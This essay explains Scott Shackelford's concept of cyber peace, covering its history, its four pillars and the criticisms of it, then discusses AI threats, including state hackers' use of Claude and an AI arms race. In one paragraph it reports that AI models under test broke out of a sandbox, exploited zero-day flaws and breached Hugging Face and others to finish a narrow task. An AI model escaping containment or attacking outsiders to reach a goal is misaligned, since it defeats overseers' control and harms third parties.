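# Scott Shackelford's idea of cyber peace and its extension to AI

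## Where the term "cyber peace" came from and the ideas behind it

Cyber peace is a term for the condition that people who protect the Internet hope to achieve. Some writers use it to mean an Internet on which states do not attack one another, while others also include human rights, access to the network and a fair way of making its rules. Scott Shackelford, who teaches business law and ethics at Indiana University, takes the broader view. He has developed it since the early 2010s in law review articles, in *Managing Cyber Attacks in International Law, Business, and Relations* (2014), and in collections he edited with others. Much of that work is about how countries and companies can protect an Internet that none of them controls.

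Shackelford took the term "cyber peace" from diplomats and scientists, a way of thinking about peace from peace researchers, and a theory of how people govern shared resources from two political scientists at his own university.

### The term before Shackelford

Others had been using the term "cyber peace" for at least three years by the time Shackelford joined the Indiana faculty in 2010. Dorfman is therefore too generous in writing, in the magazine profile *IU Prof Is 'Thought Leader' In the Fight for Cyberpeace*, that Shackelford "helped coin" it while working on his first book.

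The main evidence for the term's origin is *The Quest for Cyber Peace*, which Touré (2011) published with the World Federation of Scientists. Hamadoun Touré then headed the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for information and communication technology. In the book, the former German diplomat Henning Wegener reviewed earlier uses of the phrase. The most notable one he found was Egypt's Cyber Peace Initiative, which the country began promoting in 2007 through the Suzanne Mubarak Women's International Peace Movement. Its aim, according to *Cyber Peace Initiative; Egypt's e-Safety Profile* (Tewfik, 2010), was to empower the youth of any nation through information technology. Wegener also found that peace researchers occasionally used the phrase without defining it.

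A broader meaning dates from December 17, 2008, when the World Federation of Scientists held a session at the Vatican's Pontifical Academy of Sciences under the subtitle "The Quest for Cyber Peace". Leading physicists founded the federation in Erice, Sicily, in 1973. It had worked for years on the danger of nuclear war, and in 2001 it set up a panel on information security. Going by the program in the federation's *Erice Peace Prize 2007*, much of the day went to conflict and defense. Touré spoke on cyber defense, George D'hollander gave a NATO view of attack and collective defense, and Plamen Vatchkov talked about the threat of cyberwar. The only paper with "cyber peace" in its title was by the physicist William Barletta and the lawyer Jody Westby, and it was about recasting international law to secure cyber peace.

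The panel then drafted a declaration, and the federation's members adopted it in Erice on August 20, 2009. The Erice Declaration has six principles:

1. Governments should recognize that the international guarantee of a free flow of information and ideas also covers cyberspace. Restrictions should go no further than necessary and allow for legal review.
2. Countries should work out a common code of conduct and compatible laws, and help one another investigate crime while respecting privacy and human rights.
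3. Users, service providers and governments should keep people, above all the young and defenseless, from exploitation online.
4. Governments, organizations and private individuals should run security programs that follow accepted international practice.
5. Makers of software and hardware should try to build products that resist attack.
6. Governments should take part in the United Nations' work on cybersecurity and cyber peace, and avoid using cyberspace for conflict.

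Only the sixth Erice principle deals directly with conflict between states. The rest concern rights, crime and ordinary security work, and they put duties on companies and individuals as well as governments. This matters for judging how much Shackelford later added. In their *Introduction* to the collection *Cyber Peace*, Shackelford, Douzet and Ankersen (2022) describe thinking up to 2012 as largely about managing the damage from attacks, a description that does not fit the Erice principles well.

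The three editors also get two dates wrong. They write that the Vatican meeting released the Erice Declaration, which was released in Sicily eight months later. They also date the first use of "cyber peace" to as early as 2005, citing the book's first chapter. Its author, the international relations scholar Renée Marlin-Bennett, cites no use from 2005. Writing in the part of the book that Shackelford, Douzet and Ankersen (2022) titled *Beyond Stability, toward Cyber Peace*, she says the term entered the vocabulary "around 2008". The evidence so far supports a narrow use of the term in Egypt by 2007 and a general use from December 2008, though an earlier use may turn up.

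Wegener's 2011 chapter is the longest early attempt to define the term's general sense. He had been Germany's ambassador for disarmament in Geneva, and he chose the phrase for its political effect. He thought the word "cyberwar" led people to think in military terms, such as planning to retaliate, and that a word for the opposite condition would turn their attention to the network's benefits. Because the term had this political purpose, he held that its definition "cannot be watertight", and he expected others to add to it over time. He started from peace as a state of tranquility, free of violence and of "indirect constraints", in which people have legal and moral principles to follow and procedures for settling disputes. He added freedom of expression and access to information from a 1999 United Nations declaration on a "culture of peace".

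Wegener's open-ended definition was hard to reconcile with the legal framework he also wanted, which would define a breach of the peace. He knew that investigators often cannot establish who launched an attack, that the same technology serves offense and defense, and that nobody can reliably verify that a state has given up its cyber weapons. He still favored pledges, including Touré's proposal that states promise not to strike first in cyberspace and not to let attackers on their territory go unpunished. His colleagues disagreed on the legal form. The federation had called since 2001 for a universal law of cyberspace, but Westby, in the same book, dismissed the idea of a grand treaty as "nonsense" and wanted to amend the UN Charter, the NATO treaty and the laws of war instead. Legal scholars took up the term "cyber peace" in 2011 and 2012 and continued the dispute. Michael Preciado argued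 that treaties could not police cyber warfare at all.

### Peace as more than the absence of violence

Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist who helped found peace research as an academic field, distinguished two meanings of peace. Negative peace is the absence of direct violence. Positive peace also requires just and lasting relations between people that allow them to flourish. Two countries that have stopped shooting at each other while millions of their citizens live in avoidable misery have only negative peace.

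The wider view of peace rests on an unusually wide definition of violence, which Galtung set out in 1969. He defined violence as whatever causes the difference between people's lives as they are and what those lives could have been. His example was tuberculosis. A death from it in the eighteenth century would hardly count as violence, since it may well have been unavoidable, but a death from it today, when medicine exists to treat it, does count under Galtung's definition, even though no one attacked the person who died.

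The standard therefore rises as technology improves, and Shackelford and colleagues apply this to the Internet: the better the tools for relieving suffering, the more harm comes from leaving them unused. A hospital might lose its patient records to an attack through a software flaw, months after the software's maker issued a fix. Someone concerned only with negative peace would look for the attacker, while a follower of Galtung would also ask why the hospital never installed the fix and whether it had the money and staff to do so.

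This breadth leaves the concept without clear limits. Galtung accepted that. He thought a universal definition of peace or violence was unrealistic and was content with one that most people could agree on. Wegener said something similar about cyber peace four decades later.

The resemblance is easy to miss because Shackelford has presented Wegener's definition as an example of the narrower idea. *How Businesses Can Promote Cyber Peace*, by Shackelford, Fort and Prenkert, credits the ITU with engaging with the notion early, quotes the phrase about tranquility and the absence of violence as the ITU's definition, and contrasts it with their own "positive cyber peace". But the words are Wegener's, and the book they come from states that its chapters represent only their authors' views. The quotation also stops just before Wegener adds that peace excludes indirect constraints as well as direct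 force, which brings his definition partway to positive peace. He said much less about how states, companies and private users might achieve it, and Shackelford drew on a different literature for that.

### Many authorities instead of one

Vincent Ostrom, a political scientist at Indiana University, used the word "polycentric" for a political system that meets three conditions: it has many formally independent units, those units take account of one another when they make decisions, and they do so through cooperation, competition, conflict and conflict resolution. The second condition distinguishes a polycentric system from a fragmented one, in which units ignore one another. In 1961, Ostrom had applied the idea with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren to metropolitan areas, where cities, counties and special districts overlap.

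Elinor Ostrom, Vincent Ostrom's wife and colleague, studied how people manage shared resources such as fisheries, pastures and groundwater. She found communities that had written and enforced their own rules for using them. Theorists had expected users to ruin such resources, because each user keeps the whole gain from taking more but shares the loss with everyone else, and many had concluded that only state control or private ownership could help. She shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics for her research.

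One of her first cases was the West Basin, an aquifer under the coastal cities near Los Angeles. By the 1940s its users were pumping more water than nature put back, and seawater was seeping in. No single local government covered the basin. The users formed an association, settled how much each could take, partly by agreement and partly by lawsuit, and backed new public districts, one to import water and another to charge pumpers for refilling the aquifer. The county's flood control agency injected fresh water along the coast to hold back the sea. Each of these bodies was independent but planned around what the others were doing.

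As Marlin-Bennett points out, Elinor Ostrom and Michael McGinnis stressed in 2012 that the original theory of polycentric systems never presumed them to be automatically efficient or fair. It held only that where there are many centers of decision, citizens and officials have many chances to negotiate a solution that suits their own problem. McGinnis and other co-authors have since described how these systems can go wrong when some groups gain outsized control over decisions.

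The research center the couple founded at Indiana is now called the Ostrom Workshop, and Shackelford was its executive director when his *Cyber Peace* came out in 2022.

### From Antarctica to the Internet

Before turning to the Internet, Shackelford studied Antarctica, the deep seabed and outer space, according to a post on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog opposed to political control of the Internet. Many countries can use these places, and each has reason to take what it can and leave the upkeep to the rest. Social scientists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back or contributed, but each gains even more by leaving that to the others. Shackelford found polycentric governance effective for such problems, and he saw similar problems online, above all in cybersecurity.

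An owner who leaves a computer unprotected saves money, but a criminal who takes it over can use it to attack strangers on another continent. Because the owner bears little of the harm, they have little reason to pay to prevent it. Wegener had reasoned similarly when he called the stability of the global network a common public good, since damage to one part could spread far beyond the parties to a conflict.

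The comparison is limited because the Internet, unlike the seabed, was built by people, and its cables, machines and software have owners, many of them companies. According to a figure that Shackelford and colleagues use, private organizations manage more than 90 percent of critical infrastructure in the United States, such as the power grid. An agreement among governments would therefore leave out many of the people who run the systems. Shackelford saw private control as another reason to have several centers of authority. In passages of his 2014 book that Marlin-Bennett quotes, he warned that a single treaty or institution could crowd out good practices that grow from the bottom up. He did not trust self-organization alone either, and wanted regulators to use a mixture of "laws, norms, markets, and code".

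According to the Technology Liberation Front account, Shackelford contrasted his bottom-up approach with the "increasingly state-centric" one in forums such as the ITU, the agency that had published the first book on cyber peace.

### Shared rules or national control

Those two approaches conflict throughout Internet policy. Under multistakeholder governance, governments make rules together with companies, technical bodies and civil society. A standard example is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the nonprofit that coordinates the Internet's domain names. Supporters of cyber sovereignty hold that each state should control the Internet within its own borders. Shackelford told Dorfman that early visionaries imagined one global networked commons, but that "digital walled gardens" have developed in countries like China.

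A government can more easily watch a country's Internet traffic or cut it off when fewer networks carry most of it. In the second chapter of Shackelford and colleagues' volume, Jessica Steinberg, Cyanne Loyle and Federica Carugati give the example of Iran, where in 2011 a single point of control served more than four million Internet addresses and officials could shut down a network with a handful of phone calls. This also made Iran vulnerable, because a foreign intruder had to capture only one point. The country has since made its network more complex.

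Shackelford regards multistakeholder governance as a form of polycentric governance. Marlin-Bennett doubts that the two fit together so well. Polycentric arrangements develop as people try to solve related problems, as the water users near Los Angeles did, whereas ICANN's founders designed multistakeholder participation into it from the beginning. She also argues that participation does not bring equal power, because industry has significantly more say at ICANN than users do. She draws on the political scientist Kavi Joseph Abraham, who traces the idea of "stakeholders" to engineering and business management. Managers wanted to control a complex system, and they never assumed that workers, suppliers and shareholders were equals as citizens of a democracy are.

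Some people defend cyber sovereignty for better reasons than censorship. Touré wanted states to promise not to let attackers go unpunished. A state can keep that promise only if it has some power over the networks on its territory, so some early legal writing on cyber peace took sovereignty and state responsibility as its foundation. But a government can also use that power against its own citizens and cut off the free flow of information, which the Erice Declaration had put first.

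## What Shackelford means by cyber peace, and the objections to it

Shackelford has published several definitions of cyber peace since 2013. In all the main ones, governments, companies and others work together to reduce online threats to a tolerable level, but the other conditions have varied.

### Three versions of the definition

In *Toward Cyberpeace* (2013), Shackelford defined cyber peace as the creation of a network of "multilevel regimes", meaning rules and institutions at every level from local to global. These would clarify norms for companies and countries, and so reduce the risk of conflict, crime and espionage online to levels comparable to other business and national security risks. The positive cyber peace he hoped for would respect human rights, spread Internet access and strengthen governance through multistakeholder collaboration.

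A year later Shackelford (2014), in *Exploring the Meaning of "Cyber Peace"*, added good security practice to the aim of spreading access and called the goal "global, just, and sustainable". Shackelford and colleagues present the four-pillar version in the introduction to their 2022 volume.

| | 2013 | 2014 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What cyber peace is | Creation of a network of multilevel regimes | Creation of a network of multilevel regimes | A polycentric system |
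| Threats to reduce | Conflict, crime, espionage | Conflict, crime, espionage | War, terrorism, crime, espionage |
| Rights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet access | Access alone | Access with good security practice | Access with good security practice |
| Multistakeholder governance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stability and sustainable development | No | Only the word "sustainable" | Yes |

The fourth pillar is the biggest change, though Shackelford had been moving toward it. In a 2014 article with Amanda Craig, he wanted countries to protect their own networks and also help developing states with cybersecurity. The 2022 editors take their account of stability from a 2019 report by the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an international group of experts. They adapted their introduction from a 2021 article by Shackelford. The abstract page of an earlier draft, *Inside the Global Drive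 for Cyber Peace*, already lists sustainable development as a keyword. The pillar therefore probably took its present form between 2019 and 2021.

Not every contributor to the 2022 volume uses the new version. Deborah Housen-Couriel's chapter on sharing information about cyber threats, in the *Modalities* part of Shackelford, Douzet and Ankersen (2022), begins with a passage from Shackelford's 2014 book. That passage covers rules, risk reduction and good security practice but doesn't mention human rights or Internet access, so a government could do everything in it and still spy on its critics.

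### The four pillars

A government can violate the first pillar, human rights, without attacking anyone abroad. In the second chapter of Shackelford and colleagues' volume, Steinberg, Loyle and Carugati study digital repression, a state's coercive use of information technology to control people who challenge it or might. Their opening case is the Chinese region of Xinjiang, where the government has reportedly detained more than a million Muslims, most of them Uyghurs, in camps. Outside the camps, the authorities reportedly track people through messaging apps such as WeChat, scan faces at police checkpoints and collect biometric data. This surveillance has helped the state find and detain people, though it does not itself injure anyone. Someone concerned only with negative peace might see nothing wrong with Xinjiang's networks, since no foreign power is attacking them.

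The three scholars also consider why digital repression might spread. To repress people, a state has to identify them, know how to act against them, find agents to carry out its orders, and have suitable infrastructure. Technology can make several of these cheaper. Poland's security service had an estimated 84,000 informers in 1981, at the height of its campaign against the Solidarity movement, and a far smaller staff could now watch as many people. Digital repression can still be expensive or difficult. Authorities in Xinjiang reportedly budgeted more than $1 billion for monitoring and detention in the first quarter of 2017, and blocking a single app takes more skill than shutting down a whole network. But hidden surveillance provokes less anger than soldiers in the street, so the scholars suspect that it may also appeal to democratic leaders, who have to face voters. They do not test this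 hypothesis.

The second pillar combines Internet access with good security practice. A government that cuts off the network during protests denies access, while a company that sells millions of cheap connected devices and never fixes their flaws fails on security, even though it brings more people online. One of Shackelford's 2014 proposals, to offer free tools against malware and spyware along with open-source encryption, would serve both aims. Shackelford and colleagues noted in their article on business that Spain, France, Finland and a 2011 UN report had all called Internet access a basic human right, and if that is correct, access already belongs to the first pillar.

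The pillars can also conflict. People who go online leave records that a government can search, so wider access may make repression easier. Steinberg and her co-authors add that states trying to protect critical infrastructure have set up agencies that monitor their own citizens as well as foreigners. Shackelford's definition has no rule for deciding which pillar takes priority.

A treaty that governments negotiated alone and imposed on everyone else would violate the third pillar, multistakeholder governance, and so would a national network controlled solely by a ministry. Shackelford's own proposals do not always fit this pillar. In 2014 he doubted that countries could agree on a cyber arms treaty, or even on what a "cyber weapon" is. He suggested that the leading cyber powers form a "Cybersecurity Forum", modeled on the Major Emitters Forum for climate change, and start with norms to protect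 the financial system, air traffic control and energy. That might be a sensible way to begin, but the forum's members would all be powerful states.

The fourth pillar combines stability and sustainable development, which have little to do with each other. The Global Commission describes stability as a condition in which people can be reasonably confident of using cyberspace safely, services generally work, and states settle tensions without escalating them. An attack that took a country's banks offline would clearly violate this. It is harder to say what would violate sustainable development. Shackelford and colleagues cite the International Court of Justice, which used the phrase for the need to reconcile economic development with protecting the environment, but they do not explain how that applies to a computer network. They also call sustainable development an "amorphous" term, like cyber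 peace itself.

### How much risk is compatible with peace

The standard of comparable risk appears in 2013, 2014 and 2022 with almost the same wording. It makes the goal more modest than the word "peace" suggests. With Fort and Prenkert, Shackelford had rejected complete tranquility online as politically unlikely and technically infeasible. Under his standard, cyberattacks would become a risk that people manage without expecting to eliminate it. Shop owners treat theft and fire this way. They expect some theft and an occasional fire, take precautions, buy insurance and stay open.

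But "other business and national security risks" range from shoplifting to nuclear war. A retailer and a defense ministry would choose very different comparisons, and the definition does not specify which to use.

Even with an agreed comparison, the data are poor, as some of Shackelford's own work shows. In *Toward a State-Centric Cyber Peace*, Shackelford and Kastelic (2016) wrote that nobody knows the true extent of cybercrime. Estimates of its cost ran from $400 billion to more than $1 trillion, though Shackelford and Kastelic cited a journalistic investigation that challenged the higher figure. Shackelford, Fort and Prenkert found that even insurance companies, which are among the best placed to estimate such losses, lacked data. In the 2022 volume, Anne Boustead and Shackelford write that this is partly because researchers have trouble observing the security decisions of companies and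 agencies, which may not want to publicize them.

Crime is probably the easiest of the four threats to measure, because victims can at least add up their losses. Victims of successful spying do not know that anything was taken. Shackelford and his co-authors wrote in the business article that no cyber war had yet happened, so there was no record from which to estimate how often to expect one. A bank can compare its losses from online fraud with those from bad loans, but no one can yet make the same comparison for a whole country, or for all four threats together.

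As a remedy, Shackelford's essay *How the War in Ukraine is Impacting the Prospects for Cyber Peace*, written for his former Cambridge college, proposed a Cyber Peace Index and a set of Cyber Peace Goals modeled on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. In the 2022 volume, Rob Knake and Adam Shostack make the related suggestion of building instruments that would give the public trustworthy evidence of violations online, similar to the public seismographs that detect earthquakes and nuclear tests.

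An index would need to cover all the pillars, but it might cover mainly those with accessible data. Shackelford and Kastelic looked for signs of shared norms in the cybersecurity strategies of 34 countries by comparing what governments had written about critical infrastructure, cybercrime and governance. They left privacy and civil liberties for later research, so a country could do well on all their measures while repressing its citizens.

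### Marlin-Bennett's objections

The most thorough criticism of the definition is in the first chapter of Shackelford's 2022 volume. Marlin-Bennett thinks the four pillars deserve broad support, but she calls the concept "imprecise and woolly", a phrase the political economist Susan Strange used in 1982 to criticize the concept of international regimes. That concept survived, and Marlin-Bennett thinks it improved because its supporters had to answer Strange. She hopes her own criticism will improve the concept of cyber peace in the same way.

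Shackelford does not seem to have answered her directly. His college essay, published after the book, cites her chapter only for the history of the term and repeats the four pillars unchanged. He comes closest to a reply in the book's introduction, where he and his co-editors concede that the term "escapes easy definition" and describe cyber peace as an ongoing process of due diligence and risk management. They also write of a "spectrum" along which the Internet could move.

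Her first complaint is that the pillars are different kinds of things. Human rights are abstractions that governments put into practice through law. Internet access is the spread of a technology, multistakeholder collaboration is a preferred form of governance, and the last pillar combines a technical matter with sustainability. Treating cyber peace as a process helps a little, since a process can involve laws, machines and institutions at once, but it does not provide a way to compare a country with excellent security and few rights to one with poor security and many rights.

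A more serious objection comes from the work of the political scientist Paul Diehl, who found that some accounts of positive peace confuse what peace is with what produces it. Marlin-Bennett suspects that the four pillars have the same flaw. To test whether multistakeholder governance makes the Internet more peaceful, researchers would have to measure peace separately from governance. They cannot do this under Shackelford's definition, because a country without multistakeholder governance falls short of cyber peace whatever else happens there. The theory would be true by definition, so no evidence could count against it.

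Calling cyber peace a process makes this problem worse, because due diligence and risk management are things people do to become safer. The 2013 version was somewhat better because it presented polycentric partnerships as a way to lay the groundwork for positive cyber peace, whereas the 2022 version treated the polycentric system as the peace itself. One could repair the definition by keeping human rights as part of peace, in line with Galtung, and treating governance and security practice as possible causes of peace, to be tested like any others.

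Shackelford might refuse that repair for the third pillar. Marlin-Bennett reads him as valuing bottom-up multistakeholder governance for its own sake, and it is reasonable to think that a just peace would give people a say in the rules they live under. But then the pillar should require a fair say. At ICANN, users take part but industry has far more influence, so the governance is multistakeholder without being very fair. The definition does not distinguish this kind of governance from a fair one.

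Others doubt that polycentric governance suits the Internet. *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber War and Cyber Peace* (2021), an article sympathetic to positive cyber peace, reports an objection by Heather Roff, who has her own theory of it. Roff argues that such governance depends on a bounded community with established norms, whose members meet repeatedly and learn from one another. The water users near Los Angeles could find out who else was pumping, whereas people online are often anonymous and may never deal with each other again. Her objection is stronger against self-government by ordinary users than against cooperation among banks, network operators or governments, which know one another.

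Marlin-Bennett also objects to counting crime as a breach of cyber peace. Every society has some crime, and a country with pickpockets can still be at peace. She regards fraud, theft and software piracy as unlawful rather than unpeaceful, and would leave them to the police. Acts of aggression call for diplomacy or deterrence instead.

Shackelford's standard also allows for some crime, so the two are closer on this point than they look. They disagree about whether crime belongs on the list at all, and Shackelford has a practical reason for including it. Shackelford (2013) warned in the abstract that thinking in terms of war draws attention away from the full range of threats, and in his 2014 book he pointed to the growing number of incidents that fit more than one category.

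The 2017 WannaCry attack shows how Shackelford's and Marlin-Bennett's approaches differ. WannaCry was ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It looked like the work of an ordinary criminal until investigators attributed it to North Korea. On Marlin-Bennett's approach, the attribution made the attack a threat to cyber peace as well as a crime, although the victims' files had been just as inaccessible before. Nobody using her approach could have said on the first day whether the attack had breached the peace, while on Shackelford's it plainly had. His approach is the better guide for people defending a network, but hers is more useful to a government deciding how to respond, because police can do little about a foreign state.

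Her last objection is that the word "peace" puts preventing real violence in the same category as getting people to choose better passwords. Cyberbullying, for example, is cruel and sometimes criminal, but calling it a breach of peace obscures how different it is from Russian interference in elections. She also asks why people who mainly want an orderly market don't just say so, since business is competitive even when it goes well. Wegener had already answered that "peace" would draw people away from military thinking, which is a fair reason to use the word in a speech but a weaker one for building a scholarly definition on it. The standard of comparable risk also supports her suspicion that much of the content is ordinary security work, because an insurer could use the same standard.

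### Stuxnet and the war in Ukraine

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, attacked equipment in Iran's nuclear program. Although this was plainly a hostile act, Marlin-Bennett considers whether it was consistent with cyber peace, because it slowed Iran's progress toward nuclear arms, apparently without killing anyone, and may have made a military strike unnecessary. In another chapter of the volume, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen give this argument some general support. They conclude from a war game and a case study that leaders in a crisis tend to use cyber operations to send a signal without committing much, and that this can help them avoid war.

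The argument against Stuxnet is that it spread beyond Iran through other networks and caused financial losses. *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber War and Cyber Peace* also describes people reverse engineering the code and spreading it further. Some peace groups hold that every cyberattack is incompatible with cyber peace, however good its purpose.

Shackelford's definition does not settle whether Stuxnet was compatible with cyber peace. Stuxnet damaged stability online, and whoever launched it acted in secret, without any shared decision. But the 2022 introduction also says that cyber peace should promote security "online and offline", and Stuxnet might have done that if it prevented an air strike. Readers can cite the text for either conclusion, depending on how they rank these aims.

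Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, two months before the book was published. In March 2021, Russia was one of some 150 countries that agreed on a draft set of cyber norms, including protection for civilian critical infrastructure. By April 2022, Microsoft had documented 237 cyber operations against Ukraine. About 40 percent of the attacks were on critical infrastructure, often coordinated with physical attacks.

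In May, Shackelford (2022) admitted in *The Impact Of The War In Ukraine* that years of work on norms had not held back Vladimir Putin. He was more encouraged by Ukraine's defense. With help from Microsoft and NATO, Ukrainians had exposed malware designed to wipe the computers of ministries and banks, which he thought showed that sharing information and public-private partnerships could blunt attacks by even a sophisticated state. In the college essay, he called the invasion a setback for cyber peace but also an opportunity to enforce the norms, with penalties that increase as violations continue.

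Good defense may be only part of the reason the damage was limited. *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that cyber operations will remain a limited tool of coercion, partly because commanders cannot be sure what effects they will have. If so, Ukraine might have avoided severe damage even with weaker partnerships, and its experience supports Shackelford's approach less than he suggests.

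The war also raises a problem that none of the four pillars addresses. Shackelford concluded that states fight online as they fight on the ground, and that it was "ludicrous" to expect Russia to fight fairly on computer networks after what it had done in Bucha and Mariupol. If he is right, the worst attacks will come from governments that are already breaking much older rules against killing civilians. Better Internet governance can make those attacks less damaging, but it can do little to stop governments from going to war.

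## AI as a threat to cyber peace

Shackelford's 2022 definition of cyber peace does not mention AI. The fullest treatment of AI in the same volume is the sixth chapter, *Artificial Intelligence in Cyber Peace*, by the legal scholar Tabrez Ebrahim (2022). Ebrahim suggests that AI could be both the greatest threat to cyber peace and the greatest opportunity for it. He fears that states will compete for ever more capable systems until they build one that nobody can control, and he proposes an international corps of AI specialists as a remedy.

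### Ebrahim's arms race

Ebrahim traces AI's effect on security to its speed, scale, automation and anonymity. An attacker with AI can probe many networks at once without directing each step. Intruders can impersonate trusted users more convincingly, and their software can blend in with ordinary network activity. Defenders can use AI to scan their systems for flaws, learn the patterns of earlier attacks and stop a new one before they know who launched it.

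He leaves it unclear whether AI makes attackers harder to identify. He writes that AI handles data more anonymously than people do, but also that it helps investigators trace an attack by comparing many more clues. Much may depend on whose AI the attackers use. Small Wars Journal (2026) recounts that in September 2025 the American company Anthropic determined that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model in a large hacking campaign with little human involvement. According to Just Security, the group had about 30 targets and breached only a handful. Anthropic identified the group with high confidence, but it had an advantage that most investigators lack, because the attackers were using its product. No company can observe attackers in this way if they download a model and run it on their own machines.

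The campaign fits what Ebrahim expected of automation and scale. Other campaigns followed. According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, attackers used Claude in a month-long operation that began in December 2025 and took large amounts of data from several Mexican government agencies. In the summer of 2026, Taiwan announced an AI-assisted attack that it called the first of its kind. The suspects were groups linked to China.

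According to Ebrahim, states keep building such capabilities because each wants a small lead over the others. This is another collective action problem. A state that holds back alone falls behind, so all of them keep building and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Ebrahim adds that the race favors rich countries with strong software industries, whose companies may come to monopolize knowledge of AI.

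Ebrahim calls the end of the race "cyber singularity", a term he takes from earlier writers and uses in several ways. At first it is a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and becomes uncontrollable and irreversible. Later it is AI that surpasses humans, applied to cybersecurity, and in one passage it is a military advantage, the successor to nuclear weapons and stealth aircraft. The differences matter for his argument because a state has good reason to race for a military advantage, but none to be the first to build a machine it cannot control. A government that took the first meaning seriously might therefore slow down without any new institution. Ebrahim admits the idea is "fuzzy", but his case for cooperation doesn't need it, since ordinary rivalry is enough to leave everyone worse off.

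Loss of control has already happened on a smaller scale. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including an internal prototype, in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. The models broke out, exploited many zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers), and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other outsiders. They did this to complete a narrow test task, and nobody had ordered an attack. An accidental break-in by a machine is hard to place under any of the threats Shackelford lists (war, terrorism, crime and espionage), although it does the victim the same kind of damage.

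### The AI service corps

Because most AI specialists work for private companies, Ebrahim proposes a commission to recruit, train and retain some of them, perhaps as a reserve corps. They would share good practice across borders, and governments and other stakeholders would coordinate early enough to prevent a catastrophe. He hopes this would make the AI race more even and move AI governance away from a purely state-centered approach. The corps might also become the basis of a Cyber Peace Corps, an idea he takes from Shackelford. Ebrahim does not say who would pay for the corps or what its members could tell their own governments.

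Sharing talent would not by itself change the incentives Ebrahim describes. A state that lent engineers to the corps would still gain from keeping its best people and newest methods at home, and it would still fall behind if it alone gave up offensive work. Some of the shared knowledge would also help attackers, since someone who can find a flaw to repair it can usually exploit it too. The water users near Los Angeles pooled their expertise and also limited how much each could pump. The corps would need a comparable limit on offensive AI and a way to check that states complied, and Ebrahim proposes neither.

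American policy decisions in 2026 show how strong those incentives are, and a shortage of internationally shared talent explains none of these decisions. Small Wars Journal reports that President Donald Trump kept his June executive order on AI limited and voluntary out of fear that overregulation would hold the country back in its race with China. In May the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their models on classified systems. Just Security cites reports that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use its Mythos model for offensive operations. That summer, a presidential memorandum ordered a program for private companies to carry out cyber operations, under federal control, against foreign criminal groups.

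These deals also weaken a premise of the proposal. Ebrahim writes that nations have overseen the development of advanced AI, though he knows that companies employ most of the specialists. By 2026 the American government was getting much of its AI through contracts with companies, so a corps that those companies did not join would have little influence over the race.

The corps makes more sense as help for countries that cannot defend themselves. A United Nations listing for a roundtable on the "fair benefit-sharing" of AI in cybersecurity, convened by France and the Paris Peace Forum, notes that public-interest expertise in the field is unevenly developed around the world. Specialists on loan could help a small country's hospitals and ministries repair their systems, even if the great powers kept racing. But they would need good AI models, which a corps of specialists alone could not supply.

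### Elections and disinformation

Ebrahim also expected advanced AI to manipulate people through automated deception on social media and in politics. That danger is closer to the subject of *Securing Democracies*, a collection that Shackelford edited with Frédérick Douzet and Christopher Ankersen. Cambridge University Press published it online in December 2025, with a print date of 2026.

In the introduction, Shackelford and colleagues present the defense of democracy as a matrix with four parts:

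- **Secure election infrastructure.** The editors favor paper ballots and audits that check a sample of them. The danger predates social media: in South Africa's 1994 election, an illicit computer program at first reduced Nelson Mandela's vote.
- **Resilience of democratic institutions and civil society.** One chapter describes an experiment in which communities learn to recognize disinformation and fight it.
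- **Dynamic information sharing.** Democracies would tell one another about threats and about which defenses have worked.
- **Promotion of norms and cyber peace.** The editors want countries to develop shared expectations about conduct online and put them into practice.

Cyber peace has a smaller role here than in the 2022 volume, where it was the whole goal. Resilient institutions and shared information would both count toward it under the four pillars, but the matrix lists them separately. The editors do not explain the change or discuss how the matrix's parts might conflict. They mention that U.S. Cyber Command shut down a Russian troll farm on the day of the 2018 midterm elections, but do not ask whether such an operation fits the norms they want to promote.

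The introduction contains only a few remarks on AI, and none of the chapter titles mentions it. The editors write that the "weaponization" of AI adds to the threats against democracy, as do immersive virtual worlds that make people easier to manipulate emotionally. They also write that rapid change in AI makes disinformation harder to limit, and they quote the political scientist Steven Feldstein on governments that use facial recognition and algorithms to find opponents.

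They write that effective foreign disinformation campaigns typically need a state-backed outlet to invent a story, other media willing to repeat it unchecked, and people who carry it further, knowingly or not. In the 1980s, a Soviet agent planted a story in an Indian newspaper claiming that the American government had created AIDS, and by 1987 it had reached the *CBS Evening News*. Generative AI, which produces text, images and sound on request, makes inventing a story much easier. It also helps spread the story, but a campaign still has to win attention and trust.

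The editors wrote most of this before the American election of November 2024. They call Trump a "former President" and discuss what he might do if elected. Later evidence suggests that AI affected that year's elections less than many people had feared. Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed it in *Don’t Panic (Yet)* and concluded that the predicted large effects did not occur. Politicians' willingness to lie mattered much more than AI.

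Their main explanation is that voters are hard to persuade by any means. They cite a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. In another study, researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and found minimal effects. These experiments tested conventional campaigning, so a better form of AI persuasion might still work. But they show that a campaign gains little by simply producing more messages, which is what generative AI makes easiest.

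People can also use AI to interfere with an election without persuading voters. A false message about where to vote, for example, can keep someone at home. The Alan Turing Institute found that people misused AI in 2025 elections for financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout and "poisoning" the data that chatbots draw on. Before the 2026 midterms, the Georgetown political scientist Thessalia Merivaki warned in CNS Maryland's *Experts warn of future campaigns made fake thanks to AI* (2026) that AI tools might confuse voters close to the election. The 2024 forecasts are a reason to treat this one with caution.

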